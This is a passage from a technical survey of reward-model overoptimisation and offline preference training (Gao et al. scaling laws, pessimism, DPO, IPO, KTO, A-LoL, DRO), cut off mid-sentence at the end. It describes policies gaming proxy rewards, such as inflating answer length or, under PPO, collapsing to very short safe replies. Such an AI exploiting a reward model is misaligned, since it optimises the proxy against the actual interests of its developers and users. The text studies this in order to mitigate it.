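Measuring this effect with human raters would be expensive, because they would have to judge a great many responses at every stage of training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of the raters. They treated the scores of this "gold" model, which had 6 billion parameters, as the true quality of a response. The experiment had four steps:

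1. A GPT-3 model, already fine-tuned on human demonstrations, wrote pairs of responses to a wide range of instructions.
2. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs. The response with the higher gold score always won, so the labels contained no random disagreement.
3. The researchers trained "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
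4. They optimised the policy against each proxy and tracked both the proxy score and the gold score.

They optimised with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty, and with *best-of-n sampling*, which draws n responses from the unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. Gao and colleagues described the gold score with two formulas, in which d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

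best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β log d)

The starting policy has a score of zero. The coefficient α describes the early improvement, and β describes how quickly the proxy stops being a useful guide. Both depend on the method and the proxy. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, it returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. A developer who watched only the proxy score could not detect the peak or the return to zero.

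Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, then found that it predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is less satisfactory near the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

Larger proxies and more comparisons both led to higher gold scores. But with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance at predicting the gold model's choices. Repeating the same data made little difference. Random guessing gives an average loss of 0.693 on held-out comparisons. The loss was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four passes, but 0.655 after a single pass through 8,000.

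The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, so the larger policy didn't exploit the proxy more. The larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started from a higher score.

At a given KL divergence, runs with a KL penalty had higher proxy scores than runs without one, but no measurable gain in gold score. The penalty mainly kept the policy from moving further from its starting point, much as stopping early would have. Gao and colleagues caution that this result could be sensitive to their training settings.

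### Why the gold score falls

The experiment began with good coverage because the starting policy had written the compared responses. It was therefore also the behaviour policy, and every coverage ratio began at 1. Best-of-n can raise a response's ratio to at most n, because each of the n draws has only the original chance of producing that response, while PPO has no such limit.

On a single prompt, the gold score can fall even at small n. Gao and colleagues give the example of the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", using a 12-million-parameter proxy. The best of 10 responses by proxy score was "A sponge" (proxy 0.23, gold 0.48). The best of 100 was a confused description of a tornado (proxy 0.90, gold −0.34). The best of 30,000 was an answer about potholes with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. The curves are smooth only as averages over many prompts, and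 the gold model's scores are clearly imperfect too.

Random error in the proxy can't by itself explain the fall in the gold score. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. A response whose proxy score is 2 points above average then has an expected gold score 1 point above average. Half of the apparent improvement is noise, but the expected gold score still rises with the proxy score.

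Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that the responses move out of the proxy's training distribution. If longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may learn to prefer length without limit. The optimised policy then writes answers longer than any in the data, even though the extra length no longer helps. They report very long answers of this kind in other experiments. The explanation fits the curves, but they did not isolate it from other causes.

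It also suggests a remedy, which is to collect new comparisons as the policy moves and train a new reward model on them. Suppose a developer divides the same total distance d into k equal stages, with a new reward model for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the formula for reinforcement learning gives an extra gold score of

β × d × log k.

The formula predicts that four stages would give about 2.4 times the improvement of a single reward model at the distance where the single model would peak. Gao and colleagues did not test the two assumptions behind this prediction, and they expect the formula to fail when the stages become very short.

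### Pessimism

Collecting new labels is not always possible, and researchers in offline reinforcement learning had already studied what to do without them. Their main answer was pessimism. Suppose a learner has to choose between two actions. Action A has averaged 0.6 over 1,000 trials, and action B scored 1 in its only trial. A *greedy* rule picks the action with the highest average, which is B. A pessimistic rule first subtracts a penalty, for example one over the square root of the number of trials:

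A: 0.6 − 1/√1000 ≈ 0.57

B: 1 − 1/√1 = 0

It therefore picks A. B may be the better action, but the learner can't try it again to find out. In online learning, it often makes sense to add a bonus to rarely tried actions instead. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, point out that the offline penalty is this bonus with its sign reversed.

Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, use a penalty with a more exact justification:

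b(a) = √( log(2K/δ) / (2N(a)) ).

Here K is the number of actions, N(a) is the number of times action a appears in the data, and δ is the chance of failure the learner accepts. With K = 2 and δ = 5%, the penalty is about 0.05 for A and 1.48 for B. The formula ensures that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every action's average is within b(a) of its true value. When this holds, the action â that the pessimistic rule picks satisfies, for any action a,

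true value of â ≥ average of â − b(â) ≥ average of a − b(a) ≥ true value of a − 2b(a).

The first and last steps hold because the averages are accurate to within the penalty, and the middle step holds because â has the highest penalised average. So â is worse than a by at most 2b(a). In the example, the learner's choice is at most 0.09 worse than A, however little data there is on B.

This is the single-policy coverage guarantee. An action that the behaviour policy takes with probability μ(a) appears about μ(a)N times among N samples, so the bound shrinks roughly as 1/√(μ(a)N). For a policy that always takes a, the coverage ratio is 1/μ(a). The pessimistic rule can therefore compete with any policy the data cover, even if that policy isn't the best one. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still introduces offline pessimism with this kind of bandit.

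The greedy rule has no such protection, because any poorly covered action can mislead it. With ten actions like B, each with a true success rate of 0.3 and a single trial, the chance that at least one succeeds is 97%. The greedy rule would then select a successful one over A, although A is twice as good. Adding more rare actions makes a lucky result more likely. To rule this out, the learner would need good data on every action, which is global coverage.

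Jin and colleagues extended the argument to decisions with several steps. They define the error at each step as the value the learner should have calculated from its estimate for the next step, minus the value it did calculate. An overestimate is therefore a negative error. Apart from any failure to optimise fully, the learned policy's shortfall is

(total error along the optimal policy's path) − (total error along the learned policy's path).

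The part of the shortfall that comes from the learned policy's path is the main problem. The learner chose that path because its estimated values were high, and they may have been high by chance. Jin and colleagues call this *spurious correlation*. A large enough penalty removes the overestimates, so this part can no longer increase the shortfall, and only the uncertainty about the optimal path remains. *False Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) presents a discounted version, in which the bound is the expected sum of 2γᵗ × U over the steps t of the optimal path, where U is the penalty at each step.

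The remaining uncertainty is unavoidable. When rewards and transitions are linear in known features, Jin and colleagues proved that no method can improve on the pessimistic one by more than factors that depend on the number of features and steps. They did not assume that the data cover anything in particular, but the guarantee becomes too weak to be useful if the optimal path is missing from the data.

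### Pessimism with preference pairs

Counting trials doesn't work for language, because nearly every possible response appears once or never. A learner needs some way to transfer evidence between similar responses. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, did this with a reward that depends on a list of features. Their main analysis makes the following assumptions:

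- Each response has d numerical features, φ(x, y), which the learner knows and does not change. For a language model, they could be the output of the network with its last layer removed.
- The true reward is a weighted sum of those features, θ · φ(x, y). The learner doesn't know the weights θ, but it knows a limit on their size.
- People choose between responses according to the Bradley-Terry model.
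- The prompts used to judge the policy come from the same distribution as those in the dataset.

Zhu and colleagues proved that ordinary reward-model training converges to the true weights, but only along directions in which the compared responses differ. For example, if the two responses in every pair are equally polite, the comparisons contain no information about the value of politeness. The reward model could then have a badly wrong weight for politeness and still predict the recorded choices just as well.

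They then constructed a case with one prompt and four actions in which acting greedily on the fitted reward fails. The true weights are −1, 0.1 and 0.9.

| Action | Features | True reward | Comparisons that include it |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | n − 1 |
| a₂ | (1, 0, 0) | −1 | n |
| a₃ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| a₄ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0 |

All but one of the dataset's n comparisons are between a₁ and a₂, and the other is between a₂ and a₃. Under the Bradley-Terry model, there is a 27% chance that the rater picks a₂, the worse of the two, in that last comparison. If that happens, the fitted weight on feature one will typically be positive, although the true weight is −1. The estimated reward of a₁ then exceeds that of a₄ by the fitted weight, so the greedy policy picks a₁ or a₂, and its true reward is at least 1 lower than that of a₄.

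Zhu and colleagues conclude that the greedy policy's expected shortfall is at least 0.1 for every n above 1, though one step in their published proof assumes n is above 500. Collecting more data doesn't help because every new comparison is between a₁ and a₂, while the weight on feature one still depends on a single noisy judgement. Real datasets are usually less lopsided, but they contain features that only a few comparisons test.

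The pessimistic estimator considers all the weights that are reasonably consistent with the data and evaluates each policy using the worst of them. With linear rewards, this amounts to

pessimistic value = θ̂ · (φ̄ − v) − ρ × ‖Σ^(−1/2) (φ̄ − v)‖,

where θ̂ is the fitted vector of weights and φ̄ is the average of the features over the policy's responses. The matrix Σ records how much the compared responses differed in each direction, and ρ shrinks roughly as 1/√n. The penalty is therefore large for a policy whose features lie in directions the comparisons rarely tested. The vector v is a baseline, which the formula needs because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data.

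Suppose n is 1,001 and v is zero in the example. The penalty for a₄ is proportional to 1/√1000, because 1,000 comparisons test its only feature. The penalty for a₂ is proportional to 1, because one comparison tests its only feature. These are the same penalties as in the earlier example with actions A and B. The pessimistic policy avoids a₂, and the policy's shortfall tends to zero as n grows.

The best action, a₄, appears in no comparison, so the data don't cover it under the ratio definition of coverage. The learner can still estimate its reward because a₁ and a₂ differ by exactly the feature that a₄ has. Linear features can therefore make up for missing responses, provided that the reward is linear in them.

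More generally, Zhu and colleagues proved that the shortfall of the pessimistic policy is at most C√(d/n) ‖Σ^(−1/2)(φ̄ − v)‖, where C depends on the range of rewards and the required level of confidence. They also showed that no method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor in the worst case. The norm is the coverage term for the good policy. As in the bandit, the data need to cover only the policy the learner hopes to match.

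Zhu and colleagues also analysed rankings of several responses. OpenAI split such rankings into pairs when it used RLHF to train InstructGPT, an instruction-following model, in 2022. Zhu and colleagues proved that this approach works when combined with pessimism, but that fitting the whole ranking at once uses a large dataset more efficiently.

Their results fit the pattern that Gao and colleagues observed, and they cite that work as an example of the same failure. But the failure in the four-action example comes from one unlucky human choice, while the gold model's labels had no such noise. So the errors in Gao and colleagues' proxies must have come from limited data, limited capacity or the way the proxies generalised.

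It is also unclear how well the theory applies to large neural networks, which change their features during training. Zhu and colleagues extended their bound on estimation error to some nonlinear rewards, but the bound includes a term that does not disappear as the dataset grows. They say it may not be possible to implement their pessimistic algorithm directly with a neural network, and they suggest approximations such as conservative Q-learning. They also see the KL penalty in InstructGPT as a way to keep the policy within the data.

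The KL penalty is only a rough substitute for pessimism, because it does not depend on how much evidence the comparisons provide about a response. Later methods, such as chi-squared preference optimisation, changed the penalty to give stronger protection.

### General reward models

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, removed the assumption that rewards are linear. Their algorithm, FREEHAND, works with any specified set of reward functions, including neural networks:

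1. Find the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable.
2. Keep every reward function in the set that explains the choices almost as well.
3. For each possible policy, find the remaining reward function that makes it look worst compared with a reference distribution of responses. Return the policy that does best in this worst case.

In the tax example, several reward functions might fit the data equally well but give different scores to the worked answer C, which nobody has judged. FREEHAND would evaluate a policy that always gives C using the least favourable of these functions. If C is a minor variation on an answer that raters clearly preferred, the reward functions that fit the data might all give it a high score, and the algorithm could safely choose it.

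The reference distribution serves the same purpose as v in the linear case. Using the responses in the dataset as the reference also guarantees that the new policy is at least as good as the data on average, as long as the true reward is among the functions that remain. A policy that reproduces the reference has an advantage of zero under every reward function, so the policy that FREEHAND picks must have a worst-case advantage of at least zero.

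To come within ε of a target policy, FREEHAND needs a number of comparisons proportional to

C² × κ² × log(M/δ) / ε².

M measures the size of the set of reward functions. C measures how well the data cover the target policy, which is again a form of single-policy coverage. If the reference is one of the two distributions that generated the pairs, C² is at most the largest ratio of the target policy's probability of a whole response to the other distribution's probability of it. C can be much smaller than this bound implies if the reward functions generalise well.

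The factor κ reflects how little we learn from a comparison when one response is far better than the other. The rater nearly always picks the better one, so we can't easily tell a large difference from a very large one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, κ = 2 + exp(R) + exp(−R), where rewards range from 0 to R. Increasing R from 1 to 5 multiplies the required number of comparisons by about 870.

Zhan and colleagues also studied whether coverage of individual steps is enough. In many control problems, different paths lead to the same state, so a dataset may cover every step of a good path without containing anything like the whole path. They proved that if people judge only complete paths, covering individual steps can leave a gap that no amount of data will close. For text, the distinction mostly disappears. The state before the last token already contains the rest of the response, so covering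 that state and token means covering the whole response. Even so, small ratios at individual tokens can multiply into a large ratio for the whole response.

FREEHAND is not practical for large language models. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that step 3 is computationally hard in general. For every policy it considers, the algorithm must search for the worst reward function that still fits the data. An exact search is infeasible if both the policy and the reward function are language models. Zhan and colleagues suggest a more feasible version that replaces the strict limit on reward functions with a penalty for fitting the data poorly. Even this version would require training a reward model against a changing policy. The guarantee also assumes that the initial set of reward functions contains the true reward, which a developer can't verify.

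### What the 2023 survey says about fixed data

The survey by Casper and colleagues brought these concerns to a wider audience. Several passages deal with the mismatch between feedback data and the policy's later behaviour, though the survey also covers many other problems with RLHF, such as misleading answers that raters approve of.

Casper and colleagues, citing Levine and colleagues, write that a reward model trained on offline data is likely to misgeneralise. They treat new feedback as only a partial solution, because when developers keep collecting it on the policy's own responses, the policy influences what the reward model learns next. Features that the reward model overrates become more common in the data, and features it underrates disappear. Once the policy stops producing varied responses, raters have few chances to correct the error.

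This could happen with the three tax responses. If the reward model underrates the worked answer, the policy gives it less often, and soon the raters see only generic advice and refusals. The mistake then can't be detected from the new data, even though all of it is on-policy.

Casper and colleagues also say that developers of language models commonly carry out the three steps of RLHF one after another. The reward model is usually inaccurate outside its training distribution, which they say is precisely where the policy will learn to go. Developers usually address this by collecting new preference labels after a certain amount of policy training. Collecting them too often wastes information in the existing labels, and collecting them too rarely lets the policy reach responses for which the reward model is unreliable. Developers may not notice this in time unless they have labelled examples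 of the policy's new behaviour.

The data may be a poor match even before training starts. Casper and colleagues would ideally collect examples from a distribution close to the one the model will face in use, with extra examples that are difficult for the reward model, but users' conversations are not guaranteed to match this or any other distribution. Long conversations take more effort to judge, so including them leaves less money for other feedback, while leaving them out makes RLHF less effective for them.

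The survey divides problems into *tractable* ones, which better methods could address within RLHF, and *fundamental* ones, which would require a method that is no longer RLHF. It classes the shift caused by training the two models, the difficulty of timing new labels and the biases from data collection as tractable. The appendix briefly justifies this on the grounds that developers can reduce the shift with "synchronous learning or other strategies", address overfitting with better training methods, and curate their data more carefully.

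These reasons are not very detailed. Synchronous learning, which updates the reward model and the policy together, can also create the feedback loop described above. Casper and colleagues do class the misgeneralisation of reward models as fundamental, though they call it a marginal case. Better sampling can reduce it, but a finite sample can't perfectly represent an unlimited range of responses, and the conditions of use will always differ from those of training. So the survey treats some consequences of poor coverage as tractable and the underlying limitation as fundamental.

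Besides new labels, Casper and colleagues list several ways to detect or limit the problem:

- Developers can measure how far the policy has moved in KL divergence.
- They can train several reward models and watch for growing disagreement among them.
- They can make the policy avoid kinds of states that the reward model hasn't seen, or otherwise make it averse to risk.
- They can ask for feedback on diverse examples, adversarial examples, or examples about which the reward model is uncertain.
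- In some safety-critical situations, people may need to provide the rewards directly.

Several of these depend on a good measure of uncertainty. Casper and colleagues note that the usual measures for deep networks are heuristics and can be unreliable. Reward models trained on the same comparisons may all make the same mistake, in which case their agreement is no evidence that they are right.

The survey identifies the problem but proves no results about coverage, such as how much a method needs or how much worse a policy may become without it. Its contribution was to collect evidence from many sources and place the problem among the other difficulties of RLHF.

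Casper and colleagues also discuss supervised methods that can replace reinforcement learning. Some of these add feedback from a reward model to the usual language-modelling objective. The survey compares this group to offline reinforcement learning and includes ILQL and DPO among its examples, although DPO has no separate reward model. With DPO, the policy itself has to generalise from the recorded preferences to responses that nobody has compared.

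## Training directly on recorded feedback, from 2023

In 2023, researchers found ways to skip the sampling in step 3 of RLHF and train the policy directly on the recorded feedback. The best known is DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*. *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) calls it the pioneering method of its kind, and *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) still lists it among the standard alignment techniques.

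### Deriving DPO

DPO starts from the objective in step 3 of RLHF. For each prompt x, the policy should maximise

average of [ r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) ], over responses y drawn from π.

This objective has an exact solution, which researchers knew before DPO. To find it, we can divide by −β, which turns the maximum into a minimum, and combine the two terms into one logarithm:

average of log( π(y | x) / (π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β)) ).

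This would be a KL divergence if the expression below π were a probability distribution, but its values don't sum to 1 over all responses. Dividing the expression by its sum,

Z(x) = sum over all y of π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β),

gives a proper distribution, π*. The quantity to minimise becomes KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). The choice of π has no effect on Z(x), and a KL divergence is smallest when the two distributions are identical. So the best policy is π* itself:

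π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Suppose the reference policy in the tax example gives the worked answer C a probability of 0.001, and suppose C has a reward of 1 and the other answers have a reward of 0. With β = 1, the best policy gives C a probability of about 0.003. With β = 0.1, that probability rises to about 0.96, so a small β allows the policy to move very far from the reference.

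A developer can't use this formula directly, because Z(x) depends on the reward of every possible response. DPO avoids the problem by solving the formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

The term β log Z(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry model, which uses only differences in reward:

P(a preferred to b | x) = σ( β log(π*(a | x) / π₀(a | x)) − β log(π*(b | x) / π₀(b | x)) ),

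where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). The right-hand side now contains only policies. The developer can therefore put the model in training, π, in place of π* and adjust it until the recorded choices are as probable as possible. If the rater preferred a to b, the loss for that pair is

−log σ( β log(π(a | x) / π₀(a | x)) − β log(π(b | x) / π₀(b | x)) ).

This is the usual loss for a reward model, with the policy's *implicit reward*, β log(π/π₀), in place of the reward model's score.

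### The loss for one preference pair

Suppose that β = 0.1 and that the two models give these log-probabilities to a pair of responses:

| Response | Reference policy | Model in training | Change | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a (preferred) | −40 | −36 | +4 | 0.4 |
| b (rejected) | −38 | −42 | −4 | −0.4 |

The implicit rewards differ by 0.8. Since σ(0.8) is about 0.69, the model now assigns about 69% probability to the rater's choice, and the loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37. At the start of training the two policies are the same, so the predicted probability is 50% and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69.

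All four log-probabilities concern recorded responses, and the developer can compute the reference policy's once and store them.

Each update raises the log-probability of a and lowers that of b, in proportion to σ(implicit reward of b − implicit reward of a). This weight was 0.5 at the start and is now about 0.31. It would approach 1 if the implicit reward of b were much higher than that of a. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler method without the weight could make the model produce degenerate text.

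The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes, so it would also be 0.37 if the log-probability of a had fallen to −44 and that of b to −50. This possibility caused problems in later experiments.

### DPO's first results

Rafailov and colleagues first asked GPT-2 large to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier labelled the preference pairs and also served as the true reward, so they could plot each policy's reward against its KL divergence. Across 22 training runs, DPO reached the highest reward at every level of divergence, beating even a version of PPO that had access to the true reward. Both methods aim at the same objective, so this is probably because PPO optimised it poorly in these runs, not because recorded comparisons contain more information than the true reward.

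For a more realistic test, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, to summarise Reddit posts. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones in about 61% of comparisons, and PPO's did so in 57%. Human raters who compared the two methods directly chose DPO's summaries 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither model had been trained on, DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones in 36% of comparisons and PPO's in 26%.

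The evidence for DPO was weaker in dialogue. Rafailov and colleagues could not get a publicly available PPO model to beat Pythia-2.8B, the base model they used for DPO, so they used best-of-128 sampling as a rough substitute for PPO. DPO did about as well as best-of-128 sampling, without needing to generate 128 responses to every question.

These results were a good reason to use DPO in 2023, since it was easier to run than PPO and appeared to lose nothing in quality. But the models were small by later standards, and Rafailov and colleagues left open how DPO policies behave outside the training distribution and what overoptimisation would look like without a separate reward model. They wondered if a slight decline in performance late in the dialogue runs was an example of overoptimisation.

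### The claim that DPO and RLHF are equivalent

Rafailov and colleagues say that DPO "implicitly optimizes the same objective as existing RLHF algorithms". Their supporting theorem assumes that the reference policy gives every response a probability above zero. Under that condition, every reward function equals some policy's implicit reward plus a constant for each prompt. These constants affect neither the comparisons nor the best policy, so replacing the reward with a log-ratio does not rule out anything a reward model could have learned.

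Richemond, Tang and colleagues repeated this claim in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (2024), describing DPO as "mathematically equivalent" to the traditional approach.

The equivalence also assumes that the fitted reward is right for every response, up to those constants, and not only for the responses in the data. If the comparisons determine the whole reward function, both methods lead to the same π*. But a dataset that compares only answers A and B determines the difference between their rewards, not the reward of a third answer, C. The reward of C then depends on how the reward model generalises in RLHF, and on how training on A and B changes the policy's probabilities in DPO. The two networks have no reason to generalise in the same way, and theorists proved in 2024 that the methods need different kinds of coverage.

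DPO has the same difficulty, although it seemed at first to avoid it. Azar, Rowland and colleagues point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2024) that RLHF relies on a reward model to generalise to the new responses that the policy samples, and that DPO has no such model. But DPO's implicit reward also assigns a value to every response, including those that nobody compared.

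The derivation works with any behaviour policy, but Rafailov and colleagues recommend using the model that wrote the responses as the reference policy. When they didn't have that model, as with the dialogue data, they fine-tuned another model on the preferred responses and used it as the reference, to reduce the mismatch between the reference and the model that wrote the responses.

### IPO

Azar and colleagues were mainly concerned with a different assumption, that a reward can stand in for pairwise preferences. They wrote a more general objective:

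average of Ψ(P(y preferred to y′ | x)) − τ × KL(π ‖ π₀),

where y comes from the policy, y′ comes from the behaviour policy, Ψ is any function that never decreases, and τ has the role of β. RLHF and DPO are special cases, in which Ψ is the log-odds, log(q / (1 − q)). Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds equal r(x, y) − r(x, y′), so maximising their average means maximising the average reward.

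Log-odds have no upper limit. They are 4.6 for a preference of 99%, 9.2 for 99.99%, and infinite for 100%. Most datasets contain only one judgement of each pair, so the preferred response has won 100% of its recorded comparisons. DPO can always reduce the loss on such a pair by widening the gap between the two responses, no matter how large β is, so the KL penalty in the original objective has little effect.

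Identity preference optimisation (IPO) sets Ψ(q) = q, so the policy maximises the probability of winning, which can't exceed 1. For a recorded pair, the loss becomes

( log(π(a | x) / π₀(a | x)) − log(π(b | x) / π₀(b | x)) − 1/(2τ) )².

With τ = 0.1, the target gap is 5. The gap in the example above is 8, so IPO would narrow it, whereas DPO would keep widening it. This form also does not use the Bradley-Terry model. According to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), the evidence that IPO avoids DPO's overfitting came from a synthetic bandit experiment, which is very different from training a chatbot.

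A fixed target also has drawbacks. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that IPO can reach zero loss on a pair and still rank the two responses incorrectly. With a target of 5, this happens if the reference policy gave the rejected response more than exp(5), or about 148, times the probability of the preferred one. IPO also controls only the gap between the two responses. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that neither IPO nor DPO keeps the probability of each response near its original value.

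### KTO

Preference pairs are expensive to collect, but users of a chatbot can easily give a single reply a thumbs up or down. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) proposed a loss for such labels. They named it Kahneman-Tversky optimisation after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who argued in their prospect theory that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point.

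Let s be log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)), the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of a response. The loss is

λ_D × (1 − σ(β(s − z₀))) for a good response, and

λ_U × (1 − σ(β(z₀ − s))) for a bad one.

The weights λ_D and λ_U let a developer compensate for having many more labels of one kind than the other. The reference point z₀ stands for the KL divergence between the trained model and the reference policy. A good response reduces the loss only if its log-probability rises relative to z₀.

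To avoid drawing new samples, KTO estimates this divergence from recorded text. It pairs each prompt in a small batch with the response to another prompt, averages the log-ratios, and replaces a negative average with zero. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate is biased. It also doesn't measure changes in the probability of responses outside the dataset, so it could stay low while the model becomes more likely to produce them. Because training treats the estimate, z₀, as a constant, unlike the penalty in RLHF, the loss doesn't directly push the KL divergence down.

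KTO differs from DPO in how it treats difficult examples. The curve σ is nearly flat at both ends, so an example has little influence once s is far above or below z₀. This protects the model from some wrong labels, but Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that KTO may also ignore difficult examples that matter.

"KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" tested KTO on models with between 1 billion and 30 billion parameters, splitting each preference pair into one good and one bad example. KTO matched or beat DPO at every size, with GPT-4 as the judge. On GSM8K, a set of math problems, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 53.5% after KTO and 40.0% after DPO. With another model of that size, KTO still beat DPO when up to 90% of the good examples were discarded. Larger models also did well with KTO without earlier supervised fine-tuning, while DPO without that step led to long, rambling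 answers.

### Filtering, weighting and conditioning on scores

A thumbs up contains less information than a numerical score, which a developer can often obtain by running a reward model over an existing dataset. With one scored response per prompt, however, there is no second response to cancel Z(x). The simplest methods avoid Z(x) by adapting ordinary fine-tuning. Hu, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback*, tried three:

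- *Filtering* trains only on responses that score above a threshold.
- *Reward-weighted regression* trains on every response but multiplies its loss by exp(score/β).
- *Conditional alignment* puts the score into the prompt during training. To get a good answer later, the developer asks for a high score.

They used an 8-billion-parameter model and about 100,000 scored examples, and asked GPT-4 to rate the answers to 160 prompts from 1 to 10.

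| Method | GPT-4 rating | Hours on an A100 chip |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 6.45 | not reported |
| Filtering | 6.05 | 27.5 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 5.62 | 64 |
| Conditional alignment | 7.06 | 65 |
| PPO | 7.02 | 730 |

Conditional alignment matched PPO with about 9% of the computation, and people who ranked the answers also found the two about equal. This is the clearest example of offline training saving computation, although Hu and colleagues say they had not fully optimised their PPO system for speed. The other two offline methods did worse than the model they started from, according to GPT-4.

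Hu and colleagues admit that their framework does not account for out-of-distribution problems. Their best result illustrates the issue, because it came from asking the model at test time for answers with a normalised score of 5, when most scores in the training data were between −2.5 and 2.5. This worked on these prompts, but the model had seen very few examples of answers with that score.

### Advantage-Leftover Lunch

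Baheti, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Leftover Lunch*, also filtered the data, but with a different threshold for each prompt. Their method, Advantage-Leftover Lunch (A-LoL), keeps a response only if it scores higher than the reference policy's expected score on the same prompt. It may therefore keep a mediocre response to a hard prompt and drop a decent response to an easy one.

1. The developer fine-tunes a reference policy on the dataset.
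2. The reference policy answers a small set of validation prompts, and a reward function scores the answers. A small value network, V(x), learns to predict these scores from the prompt.
3. For each training example, the developer calculates the *advantage*, R(x, y) − V(x), and discards the example if this is negative.
4. The policy trains on the remaining examples, sampling those with a larger advantage more often.

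The update in step 4 is the average over the data of

(R(x, y) − V(x)) × (π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) × ∇log π(y | x),

where the last factor is the direction that raises the response's log-probability. The middle factor is the weight from off-policy learning, applied to the whole response. It is only approximate here, because π₀ learned to imitate the dataset and did not write it. Baheti and colleagues clip the ratio to stay near 1, since training is otherwise unstable. As the advantages are all positive, the basic method only ever pushes recorded responses up.

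Their main experiment used about 143,000 conversations from Anthropic's dataset on helpful and harmless assistants. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model with 12 methods, three times each, and scored the results with a larger reward model than the one used in training.

| Method | Average reward | Average response length |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 44.7 | 51.1 |
| More fine-tuning on preferred responses | 51.9 ± 0.5 | 43.3 |
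| DPO | 58.6 ± 0.8 | 66.7 |
| A-LoL without the probability ratio | 56.4 ± 0.6 | 40.7 |
| A-LoL | 57.3 ± 0.3 | 42.3 |
| A-LoL with a ratio for each token | 57.6 ± 0.5 | 40.1 |
| A-LoL with a KL penalty instead of the ratio | 57.9 ± 0.3 | 44.0 |
| PPO | 48.0 ± 0.2 | 16.9 |

A-LoL came close to DPO even though it used only the preferred responses and discarded about a third of those. Its results varied less between runs, and its answers were shorter and more diverse. DPO's rewards varied more than those of ordinary fine-tuning, so avoiding reinforcement learning did not by itself guarantee stability. In human comparisons with the dataset's preferred responses, the per-token version of A-LoL won 63% of the time on safety and DPO won 54%, but each figure comes from fewer than 50 judgements.

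The poor result for PPO is weak evidence about online training in general. The policy learned to give very short, safe answers, which scored well on the harmlessness prompts and badly on the rest. Baheti and colleagues conclude that PPO needs a good starting policy and a well-calibrated reward model.

They also trained a small dialogue model on Reddit replies, with a reward that added up scores for fluency, safety, engagement, likely upvotes and diversity. One dataset contained 88,000 upvoted replies and the other 87,000 downvoted ones. The per-token version reached a total of 3.28 with the upvoted replies and 3.18 with the downvoted ones, compared with 2.93 for the reference policy trained on upvoted replies. It discarded 48% of the downvoted replies. This is encouraging for developers with poor data, but downvoted replies can still be fluent, safe and engaging, so the dataset probably covered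 high-reward behaviour better than its votes suggest.

### Direct reward optimisation

Richemond and colleagues returned to the formula behind DPO and estimated the missing term. They write V(x) for β log Z(x), so that the best policy satisfies

r(x, y) − V(x) = β log(π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)).

Direct reward optimisation (DRO) trains one network for the policy and another for V, and minimises half the average of

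( r(x, y) − V(x) − β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) )².

Each scored response now has its own target. If β = 1 and V(x) = 0.4, a response with a reward of 1 should become exp(0.6), or about 1.8, times as likely as under the reference policy. A response with a reward of 0 should become about 0.67 times as likely.

Richemond and colleagues proved that π* and the correct V minimise this loss. The solution is unique if the behaviour policy and the reference policy have the same support, meaning that they can produce exactly the same set of responses. The proof concerns the loss averaged over the behaviour policy's whole distribution, but a finite dataset leaves most of those responses unscored.

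They also analysed what happens when V is wrong. The error in the log-probability of any response is at most

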